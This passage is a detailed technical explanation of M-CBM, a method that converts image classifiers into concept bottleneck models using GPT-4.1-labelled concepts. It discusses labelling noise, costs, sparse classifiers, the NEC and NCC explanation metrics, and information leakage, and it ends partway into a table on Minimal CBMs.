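The gain from showing one image at a time fits other findings that multimodal models do worse with several images. *CollagePrompt* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, a predecessor of GPT-4.1, on ImageNet. The model correctly identified 62.0% of images shown singly, 39.4% in 2 × 2 grids and 28.1% in 3 × 3 grids. Some of the wrong answers were correct labels for a neighbouring image. The grids were no larger than a single image, so each picture was also smaller, and choosing among 1,000 classes is much harder than answering "present" or "absent". But if the model confused neighbouring images in M-CBM, its labels would often be wrong too, because the grids mix active and inactive images.

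Newer models still have this weakness. In *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 85.30% with one image to 76.66% with several. *More Images, More Problems?* (2026) offers a possible explanation based on another model, LLaVA-OV. Its early layers mix information between images, while its deeper layers mostly process each image separately, so the deeper layers may be unable to correct early mix-ups.

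### What noisy human labels hide

The CUB labels contain many errors, so an agreement of 74% does not mean that GPT-4.1 was wrong about 26% of the images. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, but the worker who labelled it still marked attributes of the body and tail. Some attributes are also matters of opinion, such as whether a belly is red or rufous (reddish brown).

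Suppose the human labels are wrong at random in a share $e$ of cases, and GPT-4.1 is right in a share $a$. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e$$

If $e$ were 10%, even a perfect labeller would reach only 90% agreement. The measured 69.46% and 74.00% would correspond to true accuracies of about 74% and 80%. Random errors lower the scores and shrink the differences between methods without changing which method is best, so the ranking in the table is more reliable than the percentages.

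Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the worker and GPT-4.1 both label a bird's belly white because the rest of the bird is white, their labels agree even though the photograph doesn't show the belly.

Plain accuracy is also hard to interpret for rare attributes. If one bird in ten has an attribute, answering "absent" every time gives 90% accuracy. De Santis and colleagues do not report how often the tested attributes were present, so it is unclear how much better GPT-4.1 did than such a strategy would.

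*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by reporting precision (the share of "present" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found). It compared labels from three older models with the existing labels of three datasets. On 112 CUB attributes, Grounding DINO, the object detector behind VLG-CBM, reached 97% precision and 90% recall. The multimodal model LLaVA reached 92% and 66%, and CLIP 53% and 58%. Results were worse on the other two datasets. LLaVA did best on photographs of celebrities, with 69% precision and 67% recall, and no model exceeded 32% precision on synthetic images of coloured shapes.

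The high CUB scores do not show that these models label better than GPT-4.1. The usual 112-attribute version of CUB has species-level labels, which a model can match using knowledge of what the species normally looks like, without finding the attribute in the photograph. The prompt for LLaVA included the class name, whereas M-CBM does not give GPT-4.1 the class.

### Contaminated reference images

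The reference grid can also cause labelling errors. If a unit responds to both black eye masks and snowy backgrounds, some of the 25 reference images will show snow, and GPT-4.1 might treat snow as a sign of the concept.

To test this, De Santis and colleagues replaced 5 of the 25 reference images for each CUB attribute with images that lacked it but showed another, randomly chosen attribute. They also put one such image into each grid that GPT-4.1 labelled. GPT-4.1 wrongly marked the target attribute as present in 23.2% of these planted images and 19.8% of ordinary images without the attribute. The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.157$). The researchers conclude that GPT-4.1 mainly follows the name and that contamination has a negligible effect.

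The p-value means that if contamination had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time. The data are compatible with no effect but do not prove it. With only 293 planted images, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +8 percentage points, and a test of this size would miss a true increase of five points about half the time. The result does make a very large effect, such as a doubling of the false positives, unlikely.

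A real SAE unit could also cause worse contamination than the test did. A unit that responds to both masks and snow would put snowy images into the reference grid and many of the grids to be labelled, whereas the test planted only one such image in 25. More than a fifth of the reference images could also show the wrong feature. If snow and masks often occurred together, errors would be harder to notice than with a randomly chosen attribute. Repeating the test with units known to respond to two things would be more informative.

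### What the labels cost

For each concept, naming costs about USD 0.02 and takes 10 to 20 seconds, while labelling costs about USD 0.14 and takes two minutes. Labelling is the slowest and most expensive step in the conversion. Showing one image at a time multiplies the number of requests by 25. De Santis and colleagues give the two ImageNet costs below. The other figures follow from the cost and time per concept, assuming GPT-4.1 processes concepts one after another.

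| Dataset | Concepts | Labelling in grids | Labelling one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 278 | USD 39, 9 hours | USD 970, 10 days |
| ISIC2018 | 73 | USD 10, 2.5 hours | USD 260, 2.5 days |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | USD 370, 4 days | USD 9,250, 3 months |

De Santis and colleagues call the single-image method impractical for most applications. This is fair for ImageNet, but USD 260 is a small expense for a medical classifier, where wrong labels could do the most harm. They did not train an M-CBM on single-image labels, so it is unknown how much the better labels would improve the finished model.

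Selecting which images to label saves far more than using grids. Labelling all 1.3 million ImageNet training images for every concept would cost about USD 480,000 even with grids. Running Grounding DINO over the whole dataset instead would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

Xie and colleagues save money in another way, by first having the model pick an image's likely labels from a list of many. Their method then checks each of these with a separate yes-or-no question. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, this took a tenth of the computing time of asking about every label separately. It was also more accurate, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86.3% against 83.2%. M-CBM would gain little from this at present, because it selects different images for each concept and an average ImageNet image gets only about two labels.

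### Replacing GPT-4.1 with an open model

De Santis and colleagues also ran M-CBM using InternVL3.5, an open-weight multimodal model, for both naming and labelling. They used another open model, e5-large-v2, to produce the vectors for merging. The accuracies below are for explanations limited to about five contributing concepts (NCC = 5).

| Dataset | Concepts, GPT-4.1 | Concepts, InternVL3.5 | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 | Accuracy, InternVL3.5 |
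|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 278 | 195 | 73.70% | 71.40% |
| ISIC2018 | 73 | 38 | 72.75% | 67.33% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 1,768 | 72.18% | 56.76% |

InternVL3.5 tended to give different units similar, generic names, so more of them merged. On ImageNet, where many classes differ only in details, accuracy fell by more than 15 points. With longer explanations, accuracy averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts fell less, from 73.64% to 68.76%.

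The concept scores also matched the labels less well. De Santis and colleagues measured how often an image labelled "present" gets a higher concept score than one labelled "absent", where guessing gives 50%. This fell from 88.90% to 70.97% on ImageNet and from 90.04% to 74.49% on CUB. Each version was tested against labels from its own multimodal model, so the drop could mean that InternVL3.5 labelled less consistently, that its concepts were harder for the backbone to detect, or both.

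The experiment changed the naming, labelling and merging together, so it cannot show which of them caused the loss. Merging may itself have contributed. De Santis and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.98, but the distribution of similarity scores varies between embedding models, so the same threshold may have merged more names with e5-large-v2 than it would have with OpenAI's model.

On CUB, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, even though the concept scores were much poorer. De Santis and colleagues suggest that CUB and ISIC2018 may be more prone to information leakage, which would let the model predict the class from scores that do not match their named concepts well. Similarly, Debole and colleagues found that a CBM trained on LLaVA's labels for CUB predicted species almost as well as one trained on the dataset's own labels (F1 scores of 0.66 and 0.69), although its concept scores matched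 the dataset's labels no better than chance. High class accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concept labels are good.

Because the language model is a separate component, a stronger one can replace GPT-4.1 without changes to the rest of the method. According to MIT News, the researchers plan to label more images with a larger multimodal model.

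## Predicting the class from a few named concepts

After GPT-4.1 labels the images, M-CBM replaces the original model's final layer with a concept bottleneck layer and a sparse linear classifier that computes the class from the concept scores. De Santis and colleagues train the bottleneck layer first and then the classifier.

| Part | What it computes | What it learns from | What its training cannot change |
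|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Activations | Nothing (frozen) | – |
| Concept bottleneck layer | Concept scores | GPT-4.1's labels | Activations |
| Sparse classifier | Class scores | Class labels of the training images | Activations and concept scores |

A wrong species prediction therefore cannot change how the model scores "black mask across eyes", although it could in joint training. The scores can still contain class information from other sources, such as the activations themselves.

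On one graphics processor, each training stage took 5 to 20 minutes for CUB and ISIC2018 and 5 to 10 hours for ImageNet.

### Training the concept bottleneck layer

The layer computes a raw score $g_k(a)$ for each concept $k$ from the activations $a$. De Santis and colleagues report parameter counts that match a single linear layer, so each raw score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. For training, a sigmoid $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability, $\hat{z}_k = \sigma(g_k(a))$.

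The label $z_k^{(i)}$ is 1 if GPT-4.1 marked concept $k$ as present in image $i$ and 0 if it marked the concept as absent. Let $\Omega$ be the set of image-concept pairs that have a label. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(i,k)\in\Omega} -\left[z_k^{(i)}\log \hat{z}_k^{(i)} + \left(1-z_k^{(i)}\right)\log\left(1-\hat{z}_k^{(i)}\right)\right]$$

This is binary cross-entropy, "masked" to skip the pairs without a label. If the label is "present", a predicted probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

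"Present" labels are often rarer than "absent" ones, so a layer could get a fairly low loss by predicting "absent" almost every time. To prevent this, De Santis and colleagues weight the loss by each concept's imbalance. For example, if a concept has 100 "present" labels and 300 "absent" ones, each "present" label counts three times as much as an "absent" one.

On CUB, the layer has 512 weights per concept but at most about 330 labels for the average concept. A linear layer with more weights than examples can usually fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are meaningless, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it has learned the concepts. The results on test images are better evidence, because the scores there ranked "present" above "absent" about 90% of the time.

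### The sparse classifier

The classifier uses the raw scores rather than the probabilities, after putting them all on the same scale:

$$s_k = \frac{g_k(a) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of concept $k$'s raw score. A normalised score of 2 therefore means two standard deviations above the average image. The score for class $r$ is

$$y_r = b_r + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{k,r}\, s_k$$

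where $K$ is the number of concepts, $w_{k,r}$ is the weight of concept $k$ for class $r$, and $b_r$ is a constant.

With 278 concepts and 200 species, the bird model could have 55,600 weights, far too many to read. Training therefore adds an elastic-net penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{k,r} \left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,w_{k,r}^2 + \alpha\,|w_{k,r}|\right]$$

The absolute-value term can make weights exactly zero, while the squared term only shrinks them. For example, a single weight $w$ with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-b)^2$ would end at $b$ without a penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and only the absolute-value term, a weight with $b = 0.3$ ends at 0.2 and one with $b = 0.05$ ends at 0. With only the squared term, they end at about 0.27 and 0.045, so both concepts stay in the explanation. De Santis and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.99$, so their penalty is almost entirely the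 absolute-value term.

Normalising the scores makes the penalty fair across concepts. Otherwise, a concept with large raw scores could have the same influence with a smaller weight, and so receive a smaller penalty.

M-CBM takes this classifier from *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021), which also introduced the solver, GLM-SAGA. The solver starts with a penalty heavy enough to make every weight zero, then lowers $\lambda$ in steps to produce a series of classifiers with more and more non-zero weights. It also sets very small weights to zero after each optimisation step, as *Take 5* (2023) describes. Researchers can then pick the classifier with the sparsity they want. Changing the length of explanations requires only a new classifier, not new labels or a new concept bottleneck layer.

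It would be easier to train a classifier with many weights and show the user only the largest ones, but these can give a poor picture of how the classifier works. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights per class on ImageNet, the accuracy of an ordinary final layer fell from 74.03% to 58.46%, while that of a sparse layer fell only from 72.24% to 69.78%.

Their final layers used unnamed neurons rather than concepts, but people still understood the sparse one better. Participants saw pictures representing five neurons that the model used for an unnamed class, along with each neuron's weight. They then guessed which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the ordinary one. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

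Srivastava and colleagues found a similar problem in CBMs. When they kept only the five largest weights per class in LF-CBM, 49% of its predictions on CUB changed. Only 0.12% changed for VLG-CBM, which they had trained to use about five concepts per class, largely because most of its classes had few other weights to remove.

### How much each concept contributes

A concept's contribution to a class is its normalised score multiplied by its weight, $s_k w_{k,r}$. If "black mask across eyes" has a score of 2 and a weight of 1.5 for a shrike, it adds 3 to the shrike's score. The class score is exactly the sum of all the contributions and the constant $b_r$. This part of the explanation is the model's actual calculation, unlike a heat map, which estimates what mattered.

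Contributions explain one class score at a time. A feature that adds 3 to both the shrike's score and a mockingbird's does not help separate the two species, even if it is the largest contribution to the shrike's score. To find out why the model preferred one species to another, a reader has to compare the contributions to both scores.

### Counting concepts with NEC and NCC

A CBM can usually gain accuracy by using more concepts, so a fair comparison has to hold the length of the explanations constant. Limiting the number of concepts also reduces information leakage. Srivastava and colleagues proposed the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. For $C$ classes,

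$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{w_{k,r}\neq 0\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They recommended comparing models at NEC = 5, so that a user can easily check every concept behind a decision. To hit the target exactly, they took the classifier with the closest NEC and removed its smallest weights. In their models, most classes had around five non-zero weights and a few had more.

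NEC also limits the total vocabulary, because $C$ classes with an average of five weights can use at most $5C$ concepts. The limit is 1,000 on CUB, more than the 278 concepts available, but only 35 on ISIC2018, which has seven classes and 73 concepts. The limit is a problem when images of the same class look very different. De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples, which ImageNet shows both peeled and growing in a field. The class needs concepts for both, although a single photograph needs only some of them.

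They therefore proposed the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), which counts contributions instead of weights. Let $u_{k,r}^{(i)} = |s_k^{(i)} w_{k,r}|$ be the size of concept $k$'s contribution to class $r$ for image $i$, ignoring its sign. For each image and class, sort these values from largest to smallest and count how many it takes to reach a share $\tau$ of their total. NCC is the average of these counts over all $N$ images and $C$ classes:

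$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\min\left\{\kappa : \sum_{j=1}^{\kappa}u_{(j),r}^{(i)} \ge \tau\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_{k,r}^{(i)}\right\}$$

Here $u_{(j),r}^{(i)}$ is the $j$-th largest contribution. De Santis and colleagues set $\tau = 0.95$.

Their explanation for a photograph of a great grey shrike shows how the count works:

| Concept | Contribution | Running total | Share of total |
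|---|---|---|---|
| black mask across eyes | 4.64 | 4.64 | 54% |
| gray body with white underparts | 1.75 | 6.39 | 75% |
| white wingbars on gray wings | 1.60 | 7.99 | 94% |
| dark cap with pale cheek | 0.30 | 8.29 | 97% |
| light gray body, black wings | 0.23 | 8.52 | 100% |

The other 273 concepts add 0.0. The total is 8.52, and 95% of that is 8.09. Three concepts reach only 7.99, so the count for this image and class is four. At 90% coverage it would be three.

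At full coverage, NCC equals NEC. Reaching 100% of the total requires counting every non-zero contribution. A contribution is zero if its weight or score is zero, but a normalised score is almost never exactly zero. The count for a class is therefore its number of non-zero weights, whatever the image, and the average over classes is NEC.

At 95% coverage, NCC excludes the smallest contributions, so a model can keep more weights at NCC = 5 than at NEC = 5.

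| Dataset | Concepts available | Concepts used at NEC = 5 | Concepts used at NCC = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 278 | 253 | 271 |
| ISIC2018 | 73 | 29 | 47 |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 2,343 | 2,572 |

The relative difference is largest on ISIC2018, where the 47 concepts exceed the NEC limit of 35 and accuracy is about three points higher than at NEC = 5.

The uncounted 5% can still change the prediction, because coverage describes only one class's score and the prediction depends on the gap between two. If another species had scored 0.1 below the shrike, removing "light gray body, black wings" from the shrike's score would have changed the prediction, even though NCC does not count that concept.

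### Why "five concepts per prediction" is wrong

M-CBM can use more than five concepts for a prediction, although MIT News reports that the researchers restrict it to "only five concepts for each prediction". NCC = 5 is an average, so some images need more than five concepts and others fewer. The concepts it counts cover only 95% of the contributions, and any number of others can make up the rest. The bird model computes all 278 concept scores for every photograph, and 271 of the concepts have a non-zero weight for at least one species.

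The average also includes every class, not just the predicted one. For a photograph of a shrike, 199 of the 200 counts are for species the model did not choose. De Santis and colleagues note that one could compute NCC for the predicted class alone, which would be closer to what a user reads. The published examples suggest the result would often be similar. The shrike prediction needs four concepts, and the "bridegroom" prediction on ImageNet at least five.

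Other CBMs do choose a separate set of concepts for each image, including those in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) and *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026). *AnyBottle* puts the concepts in a fixed order and repeatedly cuts the list at a random point during training, so the classifier learns to predict from the first few concepts alone. At test time, it adds concepts in order and stops once its confidence is high enough. In the paper's examples, it reached over 90% confidence with two concepts for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear. Concepts after the stopping point have no effect on the prediction, whereas in M-CBM every concept with a non-zero weight for a class affects that class's score.

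### Reading an explanation

A class-level explanation shows the weights, which are the same for every image. On ImageNet, the classes "modem" and "radio" share concepts about antennas and about ports and switches, but indicator lights count towards "modem" and control knobs towards "radio". De Santis and colleagues draw these weights as bands connecting concepts to classes, and leave out weights between −0.1 and 0.1 to keep the diagram readable. A concept with a negative weight appears as "NOT concept", meaning its presence counts against the class.

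These diagrams can also show that the model has learned more about one class than another. On ISIC2018, ordinary moles have many concepts, while dermatofibromas, a benign skin growth, have only a few. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the large difference in class sizes may explain this.

An image-level explanation shows the contributions for one picture. Here "NOT concept" has a different meaning: the concept has a negative *score* in this image. The explanation for a correctly identified melanoma contains both kinds of entry (some names are shortened):

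| Entry | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| irregular dark blotches with asymmetric borders | positive | positive | +5.00 |
| NOT uniform brown pigmentation with regular borders | negative | negative | +1.03 |
| blue-white veil | positive | positive | +0.76 |
| clustered brown to black dots and globules | positive | positive | +0.75 |
| NOT scattered light brown pigmentation | negative | positive | −0.03 |

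In the second row, the weight and the concept score are both negative, so their product is positive. Uniform pigmentation counts against melanoma, and this lesion scores low on it, so the class score rises. In the last row, the weight is positive, so the low concept score slightly reduces the class score.

Srivastava and colleagues take a negative score to mean that the concept is absent from the image. This is only roughly right, because normalisation sets zero at the concept's average score, not at the border between "present" and "absent". Suppose a concept's raw score has one value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. If 10% of images show the concept, the normalised scores are +3 and −0.33. If 90% show it, they are +0.33 and −3. The absence of a common concept can therefore contribute a lot to the prediction, while the absence of a rare one usually contributes little.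 Real scores vary continuously, so an image that shows a common concept only faintly could get a negative score and the label "NOT concept".

Explanations built on absent features can be accurate but unhelpful. For the same shrike photograph, a version of VLG-CBM that labels every concept on all images listed "NOT red shoulders", "NOT stocky body" and "NOT large black spider" as its top three reasons. Srivastava and colleagues found that such entries made up 23.10% of the top five concepts on CUB for LF-CBM and 0.56% for the original VLG-CBM.

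### Tracing a wrong prediction

M-CBM misclassified one skin lesion from ISIC2018 as basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. The explanation showed a large contribution from "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which De Santis and colleagues say the model detected incorrectly. When they set this concept's score to zero, the model predicted the correct class.

Zero is the concept's average score, so setting the score to zero removed the concept's contribution to every class without marking it as absent. Nothing else in the calculation changed, so the result confirms that the wrong score was enough to cause the error. A user would still have to know that the lesion had no such nests before making the correction.

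Oikarinen and colleagues fixed a similar error in LF-CBM. The model had classified a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a type of hat, because the concept "a hat" scored 2.70. Setting that score to zero gave the right answer.

They distinguish errors like this from three others: a wrong or ambiguous label in the dataset, a concept the model needs but lacks, and a wrong weight. A wrong score or weight appears in the explanation, where a knowledgeable reader may notice it. A missing concept is harder to spot because the explanation has no entry for it. For example, two snake species might differ in a fine pattern that is hard to put into words, and the explanation would list only the concepts the model has.

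### How the model computes the scores

The explanation does not cover how the model computes the concept scores. In the bird model, 11.69 million of the 11.89 million parameters are in the backbone, which is the same uninterpretable network as before. The concept bottleneck layer is simple, but it combines 512 unnamed activations. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that concept prediction "remains a black-box" and that all CBMs share this limitation.

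In the lesion example, a reader can therefore find out that the score for blue-gray nests caused the wrong prediction, but not what in the image caused the score. It could have been a shadow, a hair or a patch of a similar colour. The same is true of correct predictions. If the model had based its score for "black mask across eyes" on the shape of the shrike's beak, the explanation would look the same.

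## How hidden class information can raise accuracy

Information leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the named concepts express. It can make a CBM more accurate, but the explanations then leave out part of what decided the prediction. For example, a model might give "black mask across eyes" a probability of 0.9 for shrikes and 0.7 for other masked birds. Both values mean the mask is probably there, yet the final classifier can use the difference to pick out the shrikes. A person reading the explanation would conclude that the mask alone identified the bird.

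*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and no concept covers that. During training, the model may learn to store information about spread in its concept scores. A doctor who corrected the tumour grade would then overwrite this information too, and the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

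M-CBM's class labels cannot change its concept scores in this way, but the scores come from a backbone trained to tell the classes apart, so almost any score can contain some class information.

### Undoing the concept layer

A little linear algebra shows how a CBM could match the black-box model using concepts that mean nothing. Let $a$ be the $n$ activations and $Wa + b$ the black-box model's class scores. A linear concept layer computes $K$ raw concept scores, $g = Pa + q$. The matrix $P$ has full column rank if every change in the activations changes at least one score. In that case it has a left inverse:

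$$P^{+} = (P^\top P)^{-1}P^\top, \qquad P^{+}P = I$$

Now give the new classifier the weights $V = WP^{+}$ and the constants $b - Vq$. Its class scores are

$$V(Pa + q) + b - Vq = WP^{+}Pa + b = Wa + b$$

These are exactly the black-box model's class scores. The calculation doesn't use the names of the concepts, so the names could be anything. M-CBM also normalises the scores, but the classifier can undo this too, because normalising only shifts and rescales them.

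For example, suppose a black-box model has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a class score of $2a_1$. Suppose also that the concept "pizza" has the score $a_1 + a_2$ and the concept "lantern" has the score $a_1 - a_2$. With a weight of 1 on each concept, the new class score is $(a_1 + a_2) + (a_1 - a_2) = 2a_1$. If the activations are (3, 1), the explanation lists +4 for "pizza" and +2 for "lantern". These add up to the original score of 6, so the prediction is unchanged, but the explanation is nonsense.

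Full column rank requires at least as many concepts as activations. M-CBM's concept layer is linear, judging by its parameter counts, so the same reasoning applies.

| Dataset | Concepts | Activations | Concepts per activation | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 278 | 512 | 0.54 | 200 |
| ISIC2018 | 73 | 2,048 | 0.04 | 7 |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 2,048 | 1.29 | 1,000 |

The ImageNet version has enough concepts that a classifier free to use all of them could reproduce the black-box model's 76.15% accuracy, regardless of what the concepts were called, unless an unusual number of the concept scores are redundant.

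The other two versions have too few concepts to recover every activation, but they may not need to. A prediction depends only on the differences between class scores, so with N classes, the black-box model's final layer uses at most N − 1 directions in activation space. The maximum is 199 for the birds in CUB and six for the skin lesions in ISIC2018. If the activations varied only along these directions, 278 arbitrary scores would generally be enough to recover them for CUB, and 73 would be far more than enough for ISIC2018. Real activations also vary in other directions, so recovery would be only approximate. This could explain why, in earlier studies cited by De Santis and colleagues, random words matched the accuracy of real concepts once the number of concepts reached about half the number of activations.

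Sparsity makes it hard for the classifier to undo the concept layer, because the weights in $WP^{+}$ are rarely zero. On ImageNet, undoing the layer could take all 2,648 concepts for every class, whereas M-CBM at NEC = 5 uses an average of five. Srivastava and colleagues found the same pattern with an untrained concept layer. A dense classifier on top of it recovered the black-box model's accuracy when the number of concepts approached the number of activations, and a sparser one recovered less.

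De Santis and colleagues suggest that adding more bottleneck layers might make it harder for information to leak. An extra layer would have to be sparse, narrower, or non-linear in a way that discards information, because a classifier could undo two dense linear layers of the same size as easily as one.

### Labels that give away the class

Sparsity does not stop hidden class information from raising accuracy if a single concept score already identifies the class. This can happen in VLG-CBM, whose object detector looks for a concept only in images of classes for which the language model listed that concept.

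Suppose the list for the great grey shrike contains a meaningless phrase that appears in no other list. The detector looks for the phrase only in shrike photographs, so it marks it as present in some of those and never in photographs of other species. The best way to predict these labels is to recognise shrikes, so the concept score comes to measure whether the bird is a shrike, despite the concept's name. The final classifier can then predict the species from that concept alone.

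To test this on CUB, De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept name with "bird" and a random English word of three to eight letters, as in "bird pizza". They included "bird" so that the labelling model would mark the concept as present in at least some images. They kept the number of concepts and their assignment to species the same. With these names, VLG-CBM came close to the black-box model's accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5, just as it did with real names, so it could correctly identify a bird from one or two random phrases.

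Changing the labelling so that the detector looked for every concept in every image substantially lowered accuracy with both real and random names. Accuracy again depended on how many concepts the model could use, and real names now did slightly better than random ones when explanations were short.

Given this result, some of VLG-CBM's reported lead over earlier CBMs probably came from the labelling, because limiting the number of concepts does little when one concept can stand for a whole class. De Santis and colleagues consider the original VLG-CBM "effectively a black-box" and compare M-CBM only with the corrected version.

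### Random words in M-CBM

De Santis and colleagues ran the same test on M-CBM. They replaced the names before GPT-4.1 labelled the images and left out the grids of reference images, which would have revealed the original concept to it. The rest of the procedure stayed the same.

At an NCC of 3 to 5, M-CBM was more accurate with real names than with random words. From an NCC of about 10, its accuracy was similar with either. With random words, M-CBM and the corrected VLG-CBM were about equally accurate, and far more accurate than chance, which is 0.5% for 200 species.

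The names therefore matter for accuracy on CUB only when explanations are short. This affects one of M-CBM's headline results, its average accuracy of 74.18% on CUB over NCC levels 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. At five of these six levels, meaningless names would have given about the same accuracy. The 73.70% accuracy at NCC = 5 is better evidence that the concepts contribute something.

Even at NCC = 5, the gap between real and random names does not measure how much of the accuracy comes from the concepts, because a model with real names may leak more or less than one with random names. The random-word control also removed the reference images along with the real names. Reference images improve GPT-4.1's labels, so they could account for part of the advantage of real names. Running M-CBM with real names and no reference images would separate the two effects.

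The test covered only CUB. The problem could be even worse on ISIC2018, where 73 arbitrary scores may be plenty to separate seven classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are harder to separate with a few arbitrary scores per class, but there are also ten times as many concepts to choose from as on CUB. Random-word tests on both datasets would show which effect is larger.

De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that controlling NCC reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

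### Measuring leakage concept by concept

Random words show that a model as a whole has leakage, but not which concepts are responsible. Parisini and colleagues use mutual information to measure leakage for each concept. The mutual information $I(u, v)$ is how much knowing $u$ reduces uncertainty about $v$, and the entropy $H(v)$ is the uncertainty about $v$ before knowing $u$.

Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares the concept's predicted score $\hat{c}_i$ with its true label $c_i$:

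$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Suppose there are four equally common bird species, of which two always have a black mask and two never do. Identifying the species takes two bits of information, and knowing whether the bird has a mask provides one. If the mask score took a different value for each species, it would provide both bits, and its CTL would be $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$. If it provided only the same bit as the true label, its CTL would be 0.

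The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts. Let $r(u, v) = I(u, v)/\sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}$ be the information that two variables share, relative to their uncertainty. Then

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ r(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\right)$$

Interconcept leakage (ICL) is high when two predicted concept scores share more information than the true concepts do. With this kind of leakage, the classifier may still recover the wing colour from the tail score when the wing colour score is wrong. Averaging concepts-task leakage (CTL) over concepts and ICL over pairs of concepts gives one score of each kind for the whole model.

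Leakage can occur even when a model predicts every concept correctly. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on synthetic images of three-dimensional shapes, one with ten times as much weight on the concepts as the other. Both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, the model with more weight on the concepts performed as well as a classifier trained directly on the true concepts. The other model scored 67 percentage points lower because its classifier relied on information that the true values did not contain. This model also had higher CTL and ICL.

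In a larger set of models, the scores only partly predicted this shortfall. Their correlations with it were 0.72 for CTL and 0.67 for ICL on CUB, and 0.49 and 0.41 on a skin-lesion dataset. Both scores were close to zero for "hard" CBMs, which reduce each concept to present or absent before predicting the class.

Parisini and colleagues then looked for causes:

- **Too little weight on the concepts.** More weight reduced leakage, but never to zero. With too much, the model stopped learning the classes properly.
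- **Scores with too much detail.** Raw scores leaked more than probabilities, which leaked more than present-or-absent values.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **A final classifier that is too simple.** When the class depended on the concepts in a non-linear way, using a linear classifier increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

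M-CBM has some of these features, since it passes raw scores to a linear classifier and its concept list may be incomplete. However, these experiments used joint training, in which the class loss can push extra information into the concept scores. M-CBM's class loss cannot do that, so an overly simple classifier would lower its accuracy without increasing leakage.

De Santis and colleagues do not report CTL or ICL for M-CBM. Both measures require true concept labels, which M-CBM's own concepts do not have. GPT-4.1's labels could stand in for them, but random labelling errors would make the labels less informative about the class and so exaggerate the leakage. CTL and ICL also consider concepts only one or two at a time. In the "pizza" and "lantern" example, neither concept's score reveals $a_1$ alone, but the two scores together do, so an average over single concepts can understate what a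 classifier can extract from all of them.

A low score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both measures for four kinds of CBM, with one training run each. An ordinary CBM had a CTL of 0.052, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, had 0.098. An energy-based CBM had the lowest CTL, 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so its accuracy doesn't depend on class information hidden in them.

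### Forcing scores to contain only their concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the way CBMs are trained. The concept loss trains each score to predict its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. Even a score that encoded the whole image could predict its concept perfectly, so on this view the concept layer is not a bottleneck.

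Their remedy, the Minimal CBM, adds a penalty for this extra information. For a concept that is either present or absent, the penalty is essentially the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, which is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". If every masked bird gets a score of 3, the mask score cannot distinguish a shrike from other masked birds. The setting $\gamma$ controls the penalty's strength.

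To study leakage, Almudévar and colleagues trained models on some of a dataset's attributes and withheld others that also help to predict the class. They measured how much the concept scores revealed about the withheld attributes beyond what the true concept labels revealed. The table shows this as a share of the total uncertainty about those attributes, for an ordinary CBM and for a Minimal CBM with the strongest penalty. The first two datasets contain images of simple objects with known properties, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

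| Dataset | Withheld information, CBM | Withheld information, Minimal CBM | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy, Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
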